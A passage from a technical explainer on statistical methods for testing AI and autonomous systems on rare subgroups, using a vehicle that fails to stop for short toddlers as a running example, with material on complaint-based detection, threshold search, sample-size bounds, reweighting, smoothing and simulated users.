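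A statistical test can show whether a group appears too often among the complaints. The test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) flags a group when its share of the complaints is more than β times its share of all users or encounters, which the analyst has to know. If members of a flagged group are at most b times as likely as average to report a harm, their true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, for example, their risk is at least 40% above average.

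Reports arrive one at a time, and running an ordinary test after each one would raise the risk of a false alarm. One version of the test avoids this by placing a series of imaginary bets. For each group, the analyst starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. If the group's share of reports is no higher than that, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $100 is at most 1%. With ten groups and a 10% tolerance for any false flag, the test flags a group when its dollar reaches $100.

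Toddlers account for 0.5% of the vehicle's encounters but about a third of its failures when the threshold is 90 cm. With β at 2 and the largest bet the method allows, each complaint about a toddler multiplies the money by 1.99, and every other complaint multiplies it by 0.99. If seven of 21 complaints were about toddlers, the starting dollar would grow to about $107, which is enough to raise a flag. The actual procedure starts with smaller bets, so it would need more complaints.

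The researchers tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups and β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, in May. But they chose myocarditis with hindsight. In simulated complaints about mortgage denials, where the disparities were smaller, the test needed an average of 519 reports with β at 1.2 and 9,977 with β at 1.8, assuming everyone denied a loan complained. When two groups suffer equally, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

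Reports work worst for people who can't recognize a failure. If failures with toddlers were a hundred times less likely to lead to a complaint than other failures, toddlers would make up about 0.5% of complaints, the same as their share of encounters, and the test would find nothing. Such a large difference in reporting may be unlikely for a car, but someone who reads only Zulu may not know that a chatbot has used the wrong medical term, and someone with delusions may welcome an answer that confirms them.

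### Reports before wide release

A company can start collecting reports during a pilot. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a US hospital system's limited rollout of software that writes up medical appointments. Over 16 months, 470 doctors who had opted in used one product for 50,123 appointments, and 55 of them left 467 comments. The most common safety problem was wrong medication names, doses or instructions.

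About 17% of the safety-related comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one specialist wrote so many. The over-representation test assumes that reports are independent, so it could wrongly flag a group as harmed when one diligent doctor wrote most of the reports. Counting how many people report a problem, rather than how many reports they write, would reduce that risk. The other 415 doctors left no comments, but they may have corrected errors without mentioning them.

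Following up each report helps separate real failures from misunderstandings. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that linked 107 comments on another medical scribe to internal investigations. Some led to software fixes, and in others the product had worked as designed but the doctor had expected something else.

A pilot is usually too small for a statistical test on a rare group. With 10,000 encounters and a threshold of 90 cm, the vehicle would meet about 50 toddlers and fail with five. If people reported one failure in ten, the company would have about a 40% chance of receiving any complaint about a toddler. But one detailed complaint, such as a parent's report that the car didn't slow down for a two-year-old, is enough to put toddlers on the list for direct testing. The company can also recruit families with small children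 for the pilot and ask them about every encounter.

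## Locating the threshold along a measured trait

Once small children are on the list for direct testing, the evaluator needs to find the height at which the vehicle starts to fail. The number of toddlers at risk depends on that height, and engineers need it to tell whether a repair has worked.

### Varying one trait

The evaluator picks a situation, such as a dummy walking out from behind a parked car, and changes only the dummy's height, keeping its walking speed, its clothing, the light and the approaching car's speed the same. The height might go from 70 to 110 cm in steps of 5 cm, with 20 runs at each step. The evaluator then fits a logistic curve to the results and reports the height at which the curve crosses a probability of one half.

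A simulation that varies height while holding everything else fixed needs child models of each height, because a shrunken adult model has the wrong proportions for a toddler.

The estimate also needs an interval. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws runs at random from the results, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval. If the runs come from several streets, the program should draw streets first, then runs within each street, because 20 runs on one street are weak evidence about any other. METR (2026), which measures how long a software task AI models can complete, draws families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Its intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

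A success rate of 50% at 85 cm could mean that the car stops for every child of that height half the time. It could also mean that the car always stops for half of the children, perhaps those in bright clothes, and never for the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in METR's curves, which can't separate changes in risk during a task from differences between tasks. Testing each child model several times would show which explanation is right. If the car fails to stop for the same models every time, the evaluator should look for a second trait.

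### Reading off a stricter point

Suppose the fitted curve crosses one half at 85 cm and has a steepness of 0.5 per centimeter. The car then hits an 85 cm child in half of the runs, so a child can be taller than the failure boundary and still be in great danger. For a stricter standard, the evaluator chooses a required success rate p and solves the logistic formula for height:

height = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

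| Required success rate | Height | Toddlers shorter than this |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0 cm | 27% |
| 80% | 87.8 cm | 39% |
| 99% | 94.2 cm | 70% |
| 99.9% | 98.8 cm | 86% |

The same test results can therefore suggest that the car is unsafe for a quarter of toddlers or for most of them, depending on the required rate. The evaluator should choose that rate before testing, based on how much harm one failure does.

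The stricter points are less certain because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In its work on task length, METR changed its data so that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the fitted curve became steeper. The task length for 80% success almost doubled, to over two hours, while the length for 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had distorted both points. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% point by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% point by a factor of about 2.

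The choice of curve matters even more at a 99% success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumes that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, which makes the task length for 99% success 1/70 of the length for 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead fits logistic curves, with task lengths for 80% success four to six times shorter than those for 50%. Extending those curves would put the length for 99% success between 1/99 and about 1/380 of the length for 50%. Ord, who proposed the constant-risk model, has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

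In an earlier note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% point would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them. For the car, it is safest to run many tests at the strict height itself and use the curve only to decide where to run them.

The vehicle in the running example needs a different formula, because it still succeeds 80% of the time below its threshold and its curve never crosses one half. The evaluator can fit a curve that moves between two levels:

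success = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here c, the success rate well below the threshold, is 0.8, and d, the rate well above it, is 0.999. The height b marks the middle of the drop between the two rates, whatever their values.

### Failure boundaries in simulated driving

Bulat and colleagues used this kind of test on seven driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built seven families of scenes, each varying one factor. Two families narrow the space between obstacles, two push objects further into the lane, and two change the time gap between oncoming cars at a left turn. The seventh changes the type of object at the roadside. No scene varies a pedestrian's height, so the results aren't evidence about children, but the method would work for studying them.

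For each program, the researchers estimated one curve for commitment, the probability that the program attempts to pass, and another for competence, the probability that it passes without touching anything. In one family, the gap between two parked cars shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 meters to nothing, with three runs at each step. The test car is 1.84 meters wide, and the researchers count the four narrowest gaps as blocked. The table gives the gap at which each curve crosses one half, and what happened at the blocked gaps.

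| Program | Attempts from | Passes cleanly from | Stops at blocked gaps | Driving score at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | All widths | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | All widths | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 | 52.2 |

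The seventh program, PlanT 2.0, stopped in 3 of 12 runs and scored 44.0. TFv6 attempts almost exactly the gaps it can handle. HiP-AD often attempts gaps up to 30 cm too narrow for it, and SimLingo attempts every gap.

The driving score in the last column is CARLA's usual measure, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and still scored higher than every program that stopped, because a car that pushes through completes more of its route. BridgeDrive also hit them every time but scored lowest, so the score doesn't reliably show whether a car collided or stopped correctly.

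Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often a program passes cleanly when it should go and how often it stops when it should stop. Across the three families of driving scenarios that include both situations, BridgeDrive had a higher driving score than TF++ (71.8 versus 59.5) but a lower decision accuracy (0.26 versus 0.49). Both accuracies are below the 0.50 that a car would get if it never moved.

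The researchers can't fit a curve when a program fails at every gap up to one width and passes at every wider gap tested. They instead report the widest failing gap and the narrowest passing gap as a bracket, with the midpoint as the boundary. The expert's bracket runs from 3.02 to 3.26 meters. BridgeDrive and SimLingo have no boundary for commitment, because their curves never fall to one half. With only three runs per step, a sharp switch from failing to passing looks more precise than it is, because three passes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

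Two curves would also be useful for pedestrians, one for whether the car starts to brake and one for whether it avoids the dummy. Together they would distinguish braking too late from not braking at all.

### Choosing where to test next

Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to test all seven driving programs at every step, with three runs per step. Twenty runs per step would take nearly 1,500 hours. Adaptive search needs fewer runs because it uses the results so far to place each new test where the outcome is least certain.

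The simplest version is bisection. Suppose that in one scenario the car always hits dummies shorter than 87 cm and always stops for taller ones. The evaluator tests both ends of the range and then keeps testing the midpoint of what remains:

| Test | Height | Result | Threshold must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 70 and 110 cm | Hits, stops | 70 and 110 cm |
| 3 | 90 cm | Stops | 70 and 90 cm |
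| 4 | 80 cm | Hits | 80 and 90 cm |
| 5 | 85 cm | Hits | 85 and 90 cm |
| 6 | 87.5 cm | Stops | 85 and 87.5 cm |
| 7 | 86.25 cm | Hits | 86.25 and 87.5 cm |

Seven tests locate the threshold to within 1.25 cm, whereas testing every centimeter would take 41.

Real outcomes are rarely so regular. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scene five times with the same settings and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The vehicle in the running example, with its threshold at 90 cm, handles an 80 cm toddler correctly four times out of five, so a single test at that height would probably succeed. Bisection would then discard every height above 80 cm, including the true threshold, without ever retesting them.

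Repeating each test reduces the risk of misjudging a height. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 tests at each height and counts the height as failing if the vehicle fails even once. The chance of seeing no failures in 20 tests is about 1% below 90 cm, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 2% above it. Searching seven heights takes 140 runs and has about a 91% chance of judging all seven correctly.

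With a statistical model, the evaluator can use each result without discarding half the range. If the evaluator knows the two failure rates and considers every threshold from 70 to 110 cm equally likely, the threshold has a 75% chance of being above 80 cm. One success at 80 cm lowers that chance only to 71%, but one failure raises it to 99.8%.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, developed a general method of this kind. When the target is one half, it tests near the point that the crossing is equally likely to be above or below, adjusts the probabilities, and repeats. Success rates just above and below the exact crossing are almost identical, so the method accepts any point within a chosen tolerance. With a billion possible positions, bisection with repeats needed 2.3 times as many tests. The reported advantage starts at about a thousand positions,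 so for 41 heights the simpler method may do as well. Strict targets require more tests under either method. By the paper's approximate formula, finding a 99% point to within half a percentage point takes about 16 times as many tests as finding a 50% point to within ten percentage points.

All these methods assume that performance changes in only one direction along the trait. In the CARLA family with a vending machine and waste bins beside the road, TFv6 did not drive past the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including scenes where nothing stuck out into its lane. It drove past every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. Bisection between the two ends would have suggested that a bigger obstacle is easier to pass. Running some tests across the whole range first guards against this mistake.

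### Two traits at once

Suppose the car reliably stops for anyone taller than 85 cm by day and 105 cm at dusk. An evaluator who tests every height in daylight, and then every light level with an adult dummy, will find a threshold at 85 cm and no problem with light. A 95 cm child at dusk is in danger, but neither set of tests covers that case. The US braking standard, with its single daylight test for the child dummy, has the same gap.

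To find such a combination, the evaluator has to vary both traits together and fit a curve with a term for their interaction. The boundary then becomes a line on a map of height and light. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this for a simulated robot arm picking up objects, where μ is the friction needed for a 50% success rate and m is the object's mass in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

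The required friction is 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Above about 1.4 kg, it exceeds the highest friction tested. These figures are approximate because the fit is moderately good (AUROC 0.78).

In other systems, one trait can reverse the effect of another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a program that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. The tests varied six factors, including the car's speed when it starts to turn and the angle at which it begins to straighten out. Straightening out later helped at 10 m/s, but at 6 m/s the maneuver worked only with the earliest of the three angles. Testing different angles at only one of these speeds would therefore have led to the wrong choice of angle for the other.

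The program succeeded in 90% of trials under its original conditions but met the study's standard in only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials. That drop overstates how badly it would do on ordinary roads, because the researchers also changed the program's settings, and half the speed-and-angle combinations never worked.

Each added trait multiplies the number of runs needed. Testing nine heights 20 times each takes 180 runs. Repeating these at five light levels takes 900, and repeating those at five walking speeds takes 4,500.

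### When adaptive search misses part of the boundary

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked how many successes an adaptive search would have found with fewer trials. Their search starts at the extremes of every factor, bisects between successes and failures, tests some points in the middle, and then explores around each success. It used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, while a random sample of that size would have found about 107. But the 14 successes it missed were all in two small, isolated regions, and random sampling would have found about eight of them.

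In that test, the search missed small pockets of success among failures. A car that works for almost everyone has the reverse pattern, so the same search could miss a small pocket of failures, such as short children at dusk.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, found cases in which adaptive methods did worse overall than random sampling. One method always tested the points closest to its current estimate of the boundary, and another picked representatives from clusters of such points. On a winding boundary, both kept testing the same stretches and missed others entirely, so their largest errors were bigger than those of random sampling. On the most winding boundary, random sampling did best early on, but the researchers' own method, which spreads tests along the estimated boundary, did better later. They acknowledge that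 their method may not find a separate second region if the initial tests miss it.

Some methods that allow for random outcomes have a similar weakness. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) used a Gaussian process, which estimates the success rate at untested points from nearby results and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. A popular rule for choosing the next test picks points where the estimate is close to the target and the uncertainty is large, but it tends to put too many tests at the edges of the range. Rules that account for how a result would change estimates across the whole range performed more reliably.

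Adaptive search can still be much better than random testing, especially when the aim is to find failures rather than trace a boundary. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software on 60,480 possible variations of a rear-end crash. An adaptive search found 96.8% of the variations that ended in a crash, and covered far more of the dangerous ones than random testing or a genetic algorithm. But a list of crashes doesn't show how close the software came to failing in the other variations.

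For a rare group, the evaluator should start with tests spread across all combinations and keep some random tests throughout. The search method in *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar precaution. It favors regions that contain both safe and dangerous results, but drops this preference at random, with a probability that falls to zero as tests accumulate. This helps keep the search from settling on one stretch of boundary too soon.

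### Retesting after an update

A threshold can move whenever the system changes. Bulat and colleagues retested a warehouse robot after further training on demonstrations of narrow aisles. When the training adjusted the whole model, the robot went from passing cleanly through 40 of 115 gaps that were wide enough to passing through all of them. But in a set of aisles that the training hadn't included, it went from stopping in all 15 runs at blocked gaps to driving into the obstacle in all 15. Its average decision accuracy still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a team that checked only this average would have approved the update.

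In a second version, the training changed only the part of the model that chooses actions. The narrowest gap this version could usually pass shrank from 2.25 to 1.25 meters among pushcarts and pallets, but grew from 0.90 to 1.10 meters between two heavy slabs. The increase could be due to chance, since the number of clean passes fell only from 23 to 21 out of 40.

Changing the hardware can also move a threshold. According to *Descriptor* (2026), which describes an image set for testing pedestrian detection, a car at 100 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian from at least 50 meters away. At that distance, a child about 100 cm tall is 16.5 pixels high with one camera sensor and 23.3 with another. If a detector needs a person to be 20 pixels high, it would recognize only people taller than about 121 cm with the first sensor and 86 cm with the second. The same software could miss most young children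 in one car model and detect many of them in another.

After an update, the evaluator should run the old and new versions in the same scenes and at the same heights, starting just above the old threshold. If an update raised the vehicle's threshold from 90 to 95 cm, 20 runs at 93 cm would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one failure. Those runs would miss a rise to 91 cm, which would add about 49 failures with toddlers a year, so some runs have to be between 90 and 91 cm. Other runs should use quite different heights and light levels, in case the update has created a new failure there.

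## How many tests a rare group needs

Twenty runs will almost certainly expose a failure that happens one time in five. Rarer failures take many more runs to find, and an evaluator who sees no failures needs to know how common they could still be.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a system has an unknown failure rate p and gets through n independent trials without failing. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

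(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so after 300 trials with one failure, the rate could still be 1.6%.

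Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a language model. For harms that occur once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight test suites in the paper are larger than that. Harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts require 29,956 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model with that failure rate would produce no failures on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, 95% of the time. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. A developer who sees no failures on AdvBench should report that the harm rate is probably below 1 in 174, which is more informative than reporting that no harm occurred.

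The bound assumes that trials are independent. If an evaluator runs 12 child models 25 times each, the 300 runs tell less than 300 runs with different children would. Kaur gives a standard approximation for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per child model and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same model. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 300 runs to the equivalent of about 88 independent runs and raises the upper limit from 1% to about 3.4%.

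The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases tested, so even a large number of tests with adults and no failures does not limit the failure rate with toddlers.

### Catching the toddler failures

With the threshold at 80 cm, the vehicle in the running example fails in 20% of encounters with toddlers below that height and in 2.2% of encounters with toddlers overall. The table shows how many tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one toddler failure. The last column gives the chance of seeing a toddler failure in the same number of tests if the vehicle had no threshold and failed in 0.1% of encounters with toddlers.

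| People tested | Toddler failures per test | Tests needed | Chance without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pedestrians | 0.011% | About 27,000 | 13% |
| Random toddlers | 2.2% | 135 | 13% |
| Toddlers under 80 cm | 20% | 14 | 1.4% |

The 27,000 random encounters would also produce about 27 failures with other pedestrians, so a toddler failure would hardly stand out. Testing short toddlers takes far fewer runs and gives stronger evidence, because a vehicle without the threshold would rarely fail in 14 runs. Kaur makes the same point about language models, arguing that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems perform on it.

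The evaluator doesn't know the threshold in advance, but can start with the shortest toddlers the vehicle is likely to meet. Some tests should still use taller toddlers, because a vehicle that passes a harder test may fail an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that passing a harder test did not guarantee passing an easier one for most of eight open-source driving programs.

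Fourteen runs are enough to catch a 20% failure rate but not to show that the vehicle is safe. If all 14 are clean, the failure rate with short toddlers could still be 19%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean runs with short toddlers.

### Oversampling and reweighting

A random sample of 2,000 encounters would include about ten toddlers. To measure their failure rate, the evaluator can deliberately oversample them, for example by testing 1,000 toddlers and 1,000 other pedestrians. The vehicle would fail with about 22 of the toddlers and one of the others. The combined failure rate of 1.15% is ten times the real one, because toddlers make up half of the sample but only 0.5% of real encounters. The evaluator corrects for this by weighting each group's rate by its real share:

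0.005 × 2.2% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.11%

For a safety test, oversampling toddlers is better than random sampling. It reduces the standard error of their failure rate from 4.6 percentage points to 0.46. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.07 to 0.10 points, because fewer tests involve everyone else.

The evaluator has to make the same correction within the group. If half of the tested toddlers are under 80 cm, the raw failure rate for toddlers will be about 10%. Weighting those under 80 cm down to their real share of 10.6% brings the rate back to 2.2%.

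Oversampling requires new cases, because counting the same ten toddlers a hundred times adds no information. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) resampled existing records to imitate populations with a different mix of traits, such as a higher average age. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 16 to 25 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, because a few records carried most of the weight.

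### Importance sampling and subset simulation

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a continuous trait. The evaluator draws cases from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a weight:

weight = frequency of such cases in real use / frequency in the tests

Suppose a simulator draws toddlers' heights from a bell curve centered on 80 cm instead of 90 cm. Half of the simulated toddlers are then below the threshold. A failure at 75 cm gets a weight of 0.21, because toddlers of that height are almost five times as common in the tests as on the street, and a failure at 95 cm gets a weight of 4.8. The estimated real failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of runs.

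This takes about half as many runs as random sampling for the same precision. The saving is much larger when failures are rarer. If the vehicle failed only with toddlers under 66 cm, who are about one in 740, centering the tests on 66 cm would cut the number of runs by a factor of more than 100.

A badly chosen distribution can make the estimate worse. With the tests centered on 80 cm, a failure at 110 cm has a weight of about 50 and counts as much as 240 failures at 75 cm. If the vehicle had an unsuspected weakness with tall toddlers, most test series would miss it and a few would greatly overstate it. Drawing half the cases from the real distribution prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2.

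Subset simulation estimates the chance of a very rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common steps. For collisions with children, it could work as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 realistic encounters and record how close the vehicle comes to the child in each.
2. Keep the closest 10%, which might be those within 3 meters.
3. Make small random changes to these encounters until there are 1,000 within 3 meters. A rule for accepting changes keeps common situations common and rare ones rare.
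4. Keep the closest 10% of the new set and repeat until at least 10% of a set are collisions.

If 10% of the runs in the fourth set are collisions, the estimated chance of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate takes fewer than 4,000 runs, while random testing would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

Song, Nouri and colleagues presented a recent version of this method to engineers at a carmaker (*From Research to Practice*, 2026). The engineers said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of factors in a traffic scene limits them.

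Subset simulation is hard to use on a sharp threshold because it needs a measure that worsens as a failure gets closer. If the vehicle stops well short of every toddler over 80 cm but overlooks some of those below, there are no close calls with taller toddlers to lead the search toward shorter ones. The detector's confidence score may be a better guide than distance to the toddler, since it can fall as height decreases, before detections stop.

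### Borrowing information from other groups

An evaluator who works with hospital records can't create more patients. In the test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included only six Hispanic women over 80, almost half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 members. Statisticians can improve the estimates for such groups by using data from the others. A simple formula for doing so is:

estimate = overall rate + n/(n + k) × (group's own rate − overall rate)

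Here n is the number of cases in the group. The constant k is large when the groups' true rates are similar, which keeps the estimates close to the overall rate.

Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, also uses what groups have in common. It builds the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 from a baseline, separate effects for age, ethnicity and gender, and an effect for that particular combination. A penalty shrinks these effects unless the data clearly support them. On the diabetes data, the estimates were much more accurate than raw group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, so the method is useful, but six patients are still too few to be a reliable sample. Simpler formulas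 like the one above were about as accurate.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to organizations that use the same AI model. A hospital, for instance, could improve its estimate for older Hispanic women by using other hospitals' results for the same group. The hospitals would need to share only averages and counts, not patient records.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts income from US census data, treating each state or territory as a separate user. The group estimates typically had half the error of raw averages, though in two of the 50 places they had more. For a speech-recognition model, the method reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

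Later work tries to let the data determine how much to borrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) develops such a method for school assessments. Older methods apply one fixed assumption about similarity to all areas. In medicine, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares models that borrow across one trait at a time with models that handle all subgroups of a clinical trial together.

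### How smoothing can hide a threshold

Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average, but the estimate for a group that really is different can be badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator divides toddlers into height bands and uses the formula above with k at 45, which is reasonable if the failure rates of most bands differ by only a couple of percentage points. The overall toddler failure rate is 2.2%, but the vehicle fails in 20% of its tests with toddlers under 80 cm.

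| Tests under 80 cm | Failures | Weight on the group's own data | Smoothed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 18% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 69% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 96% | 19.2% |

With ten tests, the smoothed rate is about a quarter of the true one, so the sharp drop in performance looks mild. The raw data are still evidence of a problem, because two or more failures in ten tests would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate in this band were 2.2%.

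Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) measured this effect in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*. They simulated cases of disease in 532 English districts and raised the risk in some of them. Where the true risk was three times the normal level and few cases were expected, smoothing typically reduced the estimate to about half the true value. The smoothed maps rarely showed false hot spots, but they often missed real ones where the risk was less than twice the normal level or few cases were expected.

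In the same study, the researchers also calculated the probability that each district's risk was above normal, and flagged districts where it exceeded 70–80%. This rule caught almost all of the threefold increases, even those whose estimated size was much too low. An evaluator can similarly report the probability that a group's failure rate exceeds an acceptable limit. A model that allows sudden jumps can also help. In the disease maps, such a model typically smoothed less than the standard one when the data were informative enough.

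Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased toward smaller differences between groups, which could make a system look fairer than it is. Smoothed estimates are useful for comparing many groups at once, but an evaluator who already suspects a threshold in one group should report the raw counts beside them and test that group directly.

### Synthetic cases

Evaluators can also enlarge a small group by generating artificial members. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generative model on a real test set and used it to produce new records for small groups, such as people of a particular race and age. They compared accuracy estimates from the synthetic records, and from the few real ones, with results from a much larger set of real data. The average error was 11.9 with the synthetic records and 20.3 with the few real ones.

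Synthetic records have the same weakness as smoothing, because the gain comes from patterns the generator learns across the whole dataset. If short toddlers differ from other pedestrians in a way that barely appears in the data, the generator can't reproduce it. The researchers warn that the method may fail when only a handful of real cases exist. They also recommend training several generators, because disagreement among them is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

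A driving simulator doesn't have to learn a toddler's height from data, but its images and movements may still be unrealistic. Practitioners at the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied rated 12 open questions about testing, and the credibility of simulation scored third highest, at 4.2 out of 5. To check the simulator, engineers could test the vehicle with real and simulated dummies of several heights in the same scenes. If the vehicle begins to fail at 80 cm on the track but at 70 cm in the simulator, thousands more simulated runs will make the 70 cm estimate more precise without correcting it.

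### Simulated users

Evaluators of chatbots often have a language model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic this is by giving the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same AI agent. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rarely objected to mistakes, so the agent did better with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

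Simulated users can also represent some groups worse than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to complete online shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The table compares two groups of Americans. The last column shows the average difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users on tasks of similar difficulty.

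| Dialect | Success with real users | Difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulation was less accurate for the group that the agent served worse. Chance inflates both differences because the samples were small, but the groups were similar in size, so this doesn't explain why one difference is so much larger. Among people aged 55 or over, success rates for the two dialects differed by 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

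Simulated children are harder to check. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) created simulated users in four age groups from 6 to 17, with smaller vocabularies, shorter messages and more random replies at younger ages. The simulated users' language did not differ significantly from recordings of real children on three measures, including sentence complexity. This is weak evidence of a match, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference, and children may type to a chatbot differently from how they talk to people.

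Four chatbots averaged a safety score of 0.797 with simulated children aged 9 to 11 and 0.715 with those aged 6 to 8. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which used different weights and forbidden-word lists for each age group. The researchers claim only that their simulated children are plausible, because no large collection of real conversations between children and AI exists for comparison. In 2026, *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* reported that there was still no systematic research on giving simulated children age-specific skills learned from real children's data.

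Work on simulated patients has a similar gap. *MentalHospital* (2026) found that its method made simulated psychiatric patients more realistic and more distinct from one another, with fewer invented details, than a simpler simulation did. That comparison doesn't show how a real patient would respond to the same chatbot.

A safety test needs simulated users who make realistic decisions as well as use realistic language. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that one benchmark of simulated users measures how they communicate but not what they decide. A simulated child may write like a seven-year-old yet be much less likely than a real one to follow a dangerous suggestion. Evaluators should therefore have some real members of the group complete the same tasks, and check whether the system fails in the same situations and about as often. With children or psychiatric patients, the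 tasks have to be harmless and supervised, so the riskiest behavior will remain unchecked.

A failure with a plausible simulated child is worth investigating even if the simulation is imperfect, but a test without failures is less informative. If a chatbot gets through 3,000 independent conversations with simulated children without a failure, its failure rate with them is probably below 0.1%, but its rate with real children could be higher. Sixty conversations with real children without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 5%, but that limit would apply to real children in similar conversations.

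## Estimating expected harm

A failure rate doesn't tell a company how much harm its system will do. That also depends on how often the system encounters members of the group and how badly each failure hurts them. To estimate the expected harm over a year, an analyst multiplies exposure, average failure probability and severity for each group, then adds up the groups:

expected harm = Σ N × p̄ × S

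N is the group's number of encounters a year, S is the average harm from one failure, and p̄ is the failure probability averaged over the group's members. If the members differ in a trait x, such as height, that average is:

p̄ = Σ f(x) × p(x)

Here f(x) is the share of the group's encounters that involve people with trait value x, and p(x) is the probability of failure at that value.

For the vehicle with an 80 cm threshold in the running example, this average is 2.2%, which gives 110 toddler failures a year. Using the failure rate at the toddlers' average height of 90 cm would give only five, because that height is above the threshold.

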